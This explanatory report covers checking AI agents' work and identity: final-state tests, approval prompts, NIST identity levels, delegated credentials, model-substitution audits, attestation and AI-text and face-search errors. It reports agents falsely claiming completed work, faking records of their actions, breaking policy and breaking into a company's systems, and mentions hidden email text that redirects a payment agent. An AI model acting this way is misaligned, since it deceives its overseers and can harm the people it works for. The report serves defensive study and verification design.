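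| When to check | Average time, 99% per step | Average time, 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 40.4 minutes | 42.1 minutes |
| After every 5 steps | 25.2 minutes | 31.0 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 24.3 minutes | 36.7 minutes |
| Only at the end | 25.7 minutes | 58.6 minutes |

At 99%, checking halfway and at the end is the fastest of these plans. At 95%, checking every five steps is faster, because with fewer checks the agent would often have to repeat long stretches of work.

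The calculation assumes that the agent can repeat any step. If step 14 sends money that the company cannot recover, a check belongs just before it, even if the earlier steps usually succeed. A check is also useful after a step that much of the later work depends on. If the agent misreads a supplier's account number in step 2, the payment will go to the wrong account even if every later step is correct.

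### Comparing the final state with the required one

Some tests judge agents by what they changed, not by what they say they did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read and change a database but must follow a written policy. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database would satisfy both the customer and the policy. The agent passes if the database ends in that state and its messages contain all the information the customer asked for.

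In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if it processes the bottle's return, makes no other changes, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies. Evaluators can produce the correct final database automatically by replaying the correct actions in a test environment, then compare it with the database the agent left, as *UniACE* (2026) describes.

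The brake company can do something similar by writing down, before each payment run, what should be true afterwards. Invoice 417 should be marked as paid, the bank should show a payment of €1,240 to the right supplier, and no other record should have changed. Without the last condition, the check would miss an agent that also paid two other invoices.

An agent can reach the correct final state by doing something it was not allowed to do. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass their test after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which the test's policy forbids. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes. The violations also included telling customers something false about the policy or ignoring their preferences, so these figures are not rates of unauthorised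 changes. GPT-5 identified the violations, and the researchers examined 131 cases by hand.

Im compared AI judges with a simple rule that flagged any database change in a case where nothing should have changed. Human annotators had confirmed 11 such changes. The rule caught all 11, while the main judge, which read the conversations, approved 10 or 11 of them. A stronger judge approved 6. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct cases. The rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer about whether a change was needed, and a company rarely has that answer for every request. The company may have it for clear cases, such as a ticket that nobody may cancel, and can then block the change or raise an alarm without an AI judge.

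τ-bench also measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of single attempts at the shop tasks and on all four attempts at 58% of the tasks. If every attempt had had an independent 79% chance, it would have succeeded four times in a row only 39% of the time. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Multiplying an average success rate can therefore give a misleading estimate of an agent's reliability, and a company should also measure how often it completes whole jobs.

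### False reports of completed work

*MCAIR* (2026) defines completion unfaithfulness as a final report that claims success when the agent's recorded actions do not support that claim. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such reports in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36%) they told the customer they had succeeded. If agents also claimed success in all 8,146 successful runs, about 7% of their success claims were false.

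False reports made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but 3% in telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. Independent checking may discourage false reports, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the tasks differed in other ways. On AppWorld, a set of simulated personal-app tasks, agents built on older models recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they gave a verdict.

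Recent models have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers asked the agents to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

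| Result | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed a file and said the review was incomplete | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed a file and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed a file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

More than half of the reports were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents were more likely to complete the review when they were required to delegate some of the work to other agents. But when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

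The rates may be lower in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They think training may reward reports that look complete. In 2025 OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, saying that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Asking another AI model to read the conversation is a weak check on an agent's report that it completed a task. In Advani's tests, the models used as judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. When each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the best judge found 13% of the false reports, while a simple program trained on word patterns found 72%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and used on shop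 tasks, or the reverse.

Checking the result in the system the agent acted on is more direct. The clerk can check the bank's records to confirm that the bank sent the money, not just that it received the instruction. The agent must not be able to alter these records. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked records of the agents' actions.

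Agents can also complete a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a model controlling a simulated body reached its goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them. If the payment agent did this, a clerk who relied on its report might pay the supplier twice.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests; an earlier figure was 93%. A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

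Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the other evidence on reviewers' inattention. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

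The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about the consequences. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default. But the experiment measured detection directly, unlike an approval rate.

A prompt can cost more than it saves if the programmer answering it catches too few dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 10,000 would cause €5,000 of damage, so the expected loss is €0.50 per command, and answering each prompt takes €0.10 of the programmer's time. If she catches 90% of dangerous commands, each prompt prevents an average loss of €0.45. If she catches 13.6%, it prevents about €0.07, and at 5% it prevents less than €0.03, both below the €0.10 cost of answering.

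Prompts also protect nobody who has turned them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error. The brake company could ask its manager to approve the week's payment list once, with new suppliers and unusually large amounts at the top, instead of sending her 61 separate requests. The payment system would then have to block any payment that differed from the approved list.

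## Checking identity claims: who or what is acting, speaking or answering

A bank that receives a payment request from the brake company's agent also has to know who is asking. Suppose the company itself receives a message from an AI agent that says it works for Ana Ruiz, the finance manager of a brake-pad supplier. The agent asks the company to send future payments to a new account. It attaches a scanned letter from the supplier and a summary of unpaid invoices that, it says, a well-known AI model wrote. The message raises five separate identity claims:

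| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The person is Ana Ruiz | She proved her identity when she registered and has logged in with her own security key | Whether she sent this agent |
| The agent acts for her | A credential that she granted to the agent | Whether she wanted this change |
| The named model wrote the summary | A signed statement from the hardware that ran the model | Whether the summary is accurate |
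| The letter came from the supplier | The supplier's digital signature on the file | Whether the letter is true |
| AI made the letter | A record signed by the AI tool | Whether the supplier approved it |

Even if all five claims are true, the account number could be wrong, because Ruiz may have mistyped it or may be stealing from her employer. To check the account number, a clerk should call the supplier's accounts department on a phone number the company already has.

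### Identity levels for people

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) set out a detailed system for deciding how much proof of identity a use requires. The system has three functions, each with its own levels. Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. Authentication establishes that the person logging in is the one who registered. Federation lets one organisation rely on another's login, as when a website offers "Sign in with Google".

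| Level | Identity proofing | Authentication | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits large-scale attacks that use invented identities or stolen personal data | Gives minimal protection, mainly against attacks on passwords | Protects against forged login messages |
| 2 | Also protects against basic forgery and deception | Requires more than one factor, such as a password and a phone | Also protects against an attacker who inserts a login message |
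| 3 | Also protects against advanced forgery and deception | Requires a method that resists phishing | Also protects against a compromised login provider |

An organisation first describes its service and the groups of people who use it. For each group, it must consider at least five kinds of harm an impostor could do: disruption of the organisation's work, damage to reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. It rates the harm as low, moderate or high and uses the combined rating to choose starting levels.

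The levels for one service can differ. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, a service needs no identity proofing if it can work without personal information, or if false information from users would do no significant harm.

| | Newsletter account | Benefits payment |
|---|---|---|
| What an impostor could do | Change which newsletters someone receives | Divert someone's income to another account |
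| Identity proofing | None | Level 2 |
| Authentication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Federation, if used | Level 1 | Level 2 |

If the newsletter account also displayed the subscriber's home address, it would need level 2 authentication, though the publisher would still have no reason to ask for a passport. For benefits, NIST gives changing where a payment goes as an example of a use that needs level 2 proofing. A benefits administrator who can open thousands of people's records would need level 3.

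NIST also requires organisations to consider the harm that the identity check itself could do. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit and 500 of them are impostors. A document check stops 450 impostors but also fails 3% of the genuine applicants, or 2,985 people, so about 87% of those it turns away are genuine. The agency could keep the check but give people another way to prove their identity. NIST suggests in-person appointments at places such as post offices and community centres for people without the fast internet connection that remote proofing needs.

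These levels concern identity alone. A claimant who passes the strictest check can still lie about her income, so the agency needs payroll or tax records to verify it.

### Agents that act for someone

In these guidelines, "person" means a human being. NIST notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines, or programs that use an interface on someone's behalf. A company that wants to identify AI agents therefore needs other guidance.

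The simplest arrangement is to give the agent its user's password, but then the bank cannot tell whether the user or the agent made a payment, and the user can't stop the agent without changing her login. A delegated credential avoids both problems. The brake company's manager logs in to the bank and approves the agent, and the bank issues the agent a token, a digital pass that expires after a set time. The token can identify the manager and the agent separately and include limits on what the agent may do. OAuth 2.0, a widely used internet standard, works this way.

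Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. Signed requests reduce this risk. The agent signs the details of each request with a private cryptographic key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes €1,240 to €12,400 on the way, the signature no longer matches. An exact copy of the original request would still pass this check, so each request also needs a timestamp and a unique number that the bank will accept only once.

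A valid signature shows that someone or something with the agent's key signed the request, but not that the agent understood its instructions. If a supplier's email contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a thief, and the agent obeys, the fraudulent payment will still have a valid signature. The token's limits on scope and amount then determine how much the thief can take.

By late 2026, NIST had started work on identity for agents but had not produced a standard or guide. It published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the paper proposes a demonstration with commercially available technologies that would lead to a practical guide. NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal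 responses. Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as planned in the abstract of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. For now, companies have to combine existing standards themselves.

### Testing which model is answering

A company that buys access to an AI model usually receives only text. Suppose the brake company pays a reseller for a large model to read its orders. The reseller could save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the promised one (storing its numbers less precisely).

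Asking a model what it is gives very weak evidence of its identity. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models hidden instructions saying they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models generally repeated that claim when asked. Even without such instructions, models could usually name their family but not their size or whether they were quantized.

A statistical test compares the reseller's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent 20 to 25 prompts to each, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, their test counts the positions at which the two have the same piece of text. It then calculates

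average match within the trusted answers + average match within the reseller's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

Suppose two trusted answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two of the reseller's answers match in 14, and a trusted answer matches a reseller's answer in 9. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the same model had produced both groups, the three averages would be similar and the result would be close to 0. To check whether chance could explain the 8, the tester pools all the answers, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, repeating this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give 8 or more, chance is a poor explanation.

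In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected that share of real differences such as quantization. It detected nearly every complete change of model, but only about 75% of some swaps within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say the company did not see the results before publication.

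A flag means that the reseller's answers differ from the trusted copy's. It doesn't prove that the reseller used another model, because quantization, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented setting could also cause the difference. Still, some differences were large, and one company's version of Llama 3 was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Cai and colleagues found several ways to defeat such tests:

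- When only 20% of answers came from a quantized model, the statistical test did no better than chance. For smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every answer did.
- Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about 50% of the time when they tried to distinguish quantized models from the originals, which is the same as guessing.
- A provider that recognises a standard test question can send it to the promised model and send ordinary questions to a cheaper one.

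An auditor can get stronger evidence from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. But the provider has to supply them, the auditor needs the original model for comparison, and the values differ slightly even between servers running that model.

Honest providers also use different settings, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this. It runs the promised model on the auditor's own computer and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers is to that model. It then calculates

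score = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A typical answer scores about 0. The test first adjusts for the provider's temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, so that the scores balance around 0. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more of these than an honest provider would normally produce.

When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the test used 200 requests and caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, including a version of Gao and colleagues' method, never caught it in the settings where TokenRhythm compared them. The new test falsely flagged each honest provider at most 6.9% of the time, and the requests cost less than $0.16 per audit. But with ordinary user settings, it never detected one older release of the same model that gave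 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. TokenRhythm tested its own method against its own adaptations of rival methods, so independent results would be more convincing. The method also requires a copy of the promised model, which buyers of closed models such as GPT or Claude don't have.

Buyers of closed models can compare a reseller with the developer's own interface. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. Of 24 interfaces, 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers, and another 3 differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's interface and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and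 colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence, but not proof, that a service uses that model. Passing the test also does not verify later requests, because the service could change models the next day.

For many uses, the buyer can test the work instead of checking which model produced it. The brake company needs accurate order entries, so if a random sample shows that the reseller's system makes few enough errors, the model's identity may not matter much. The company could still complain that it did not get what it paid for. Testing the work is not enough for a scientist who publishes a finding about a particular model, because the finding is false if another model gave the answers. Zhang and colleagues found shadow APIs in the code of 187 research papers.

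### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

A provider can use hardware attestation to prove which model it runs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, calculate a hash of the program and model, and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The buyer compares the hash with the one the model's developer has published. If the hashes match and the hardware is sound, the provider is running that exact model.

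Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed a small Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at a time, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens (pieces of words) per second, which would raise the computing cost per token by about 3%. With a single request, output fell from 117 to 99, which would raise the cost by about 18%. These increases could differ for larger models that run on many processors.

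Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and moves the buyer's trust to the hardware manufacturer. It is also weakest against someone who can open the machine, and the provider, whom the buyer is trying to check, usually has the machine in its own data centre. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They showed that it could undermine Nvidia's attestation too.

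A cryptographic proof of inference does not require trust in hardware. The provider supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the buyer can check it quickly without seeing the model. Producing the proof is slow. The 2024 paper zkLLM reports just under 15 minutes for a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The 2025 paper zkPyTorch reports about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model, at which speed proving a 300-token answer would take 12.5 hours. Proving has become much faster since 2022, when a small image model in Gao and colleagues' example needed 41 minutes per prediction. At these published speeds, it is still far too slow for routine work such as reading orders, but it could be acceptable for a few answers that a court or regulator needs to rely on.

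Neither method shows that an answer is true. If the genuine model misreads an order for 40 brakes as 400, the attestation and the proof will both still be valid.

### Signed files

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, lets a camera or program attach a signed record to a file. The record can list the device or AI tool that made the file and the edits made to it, and it includes a hash of the file's contents. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the holder of a particular key signed the record and nobody has changed the file since.

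The statements can still be false or misleading. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a computer screen showing a fake image. The signing device can also be faulty. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found that its multiple-exposure feature could make the camera sign an image it had not taken.

A missing signature is usually weak evidence that a file is fake. Many cameras do not sign their photographs, many websites remove the signature when someone uploads a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. Suppose half the photographs in a collection are fake, and 5% of the genuine ones have a signature but none of the fakes do. An unsigned photograph then has about a 51% chance of being fake (1 / 1.95), up from 50% before the check. A missing signature is much stronger evidence if the claimed source always signs. If a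 supplier has signed every letter for two years, an unsigned letter with a new account number is a good reason to phone the supplier.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Most texts have no signed record, so AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns in the writing. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 95% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones.

| Share written by AI | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
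|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |

As with any check, how likely a flag is to be right depends on the base rate. Even in the first row, one in six flagged students wrote their own essay. A flag may justify asking a student about her argument or looking at her earlier drafts, but acting on the flag alone would punish 95 innocent students.

The false-positive rate can also be much higher for some writers than for others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written. If 5% of essays are AI-written and a detector with that false-positive rate catches 95% of them, only about 8% of the essays it flags would be AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but a university should ask for error rates on writers like its own students.

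Some AI companies mark their models' output with a watermark, a hidden pattern that the company's own software can detect. Finding a watermark is stronger evidence that a text is AI-generated than a score from an AI-text detector. Not finding one shows little, because the text could have come from another company's model, or someone could have rewritten it.

### Face searches

Face recognition software can compare a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport, or search a whole database for anyone who resembles a face in an image. The same error rate has different effects in the two cases. If the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, someone using another person's passport has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. But a search of 10 million records makes 10 million comparisons, so it produces ten false matches on average.

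The search will return about 10 false matches, plus the right one if the person is in the database and the search finds them. Reducing the average to one false match in ten searches would require a false-match rate of one in 100 million, and a threshold that strict would also miss more of the right people.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Remote identification includes searching a database for a face from a street camera. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule was due to apply from August 2026,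 but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has delayed the Act's high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for biometric systems of this kind.

The second reviewer may add little, because the software selects people who look alike, so the same faces are likely to fool both reviewers.

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's security video with his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of six photographs, but she had not seen the theft, only the same video. Her choice was therefore a second opinion about whether he looked like the thief, and added almost no independent evidence. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

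Under a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000, and its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search or a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need other evidence linking the person to the crime, such as a phone's location. That kind of evidence could have cleared Williams, because he had posted a video from his car on the way home from work at about the time of the theft.
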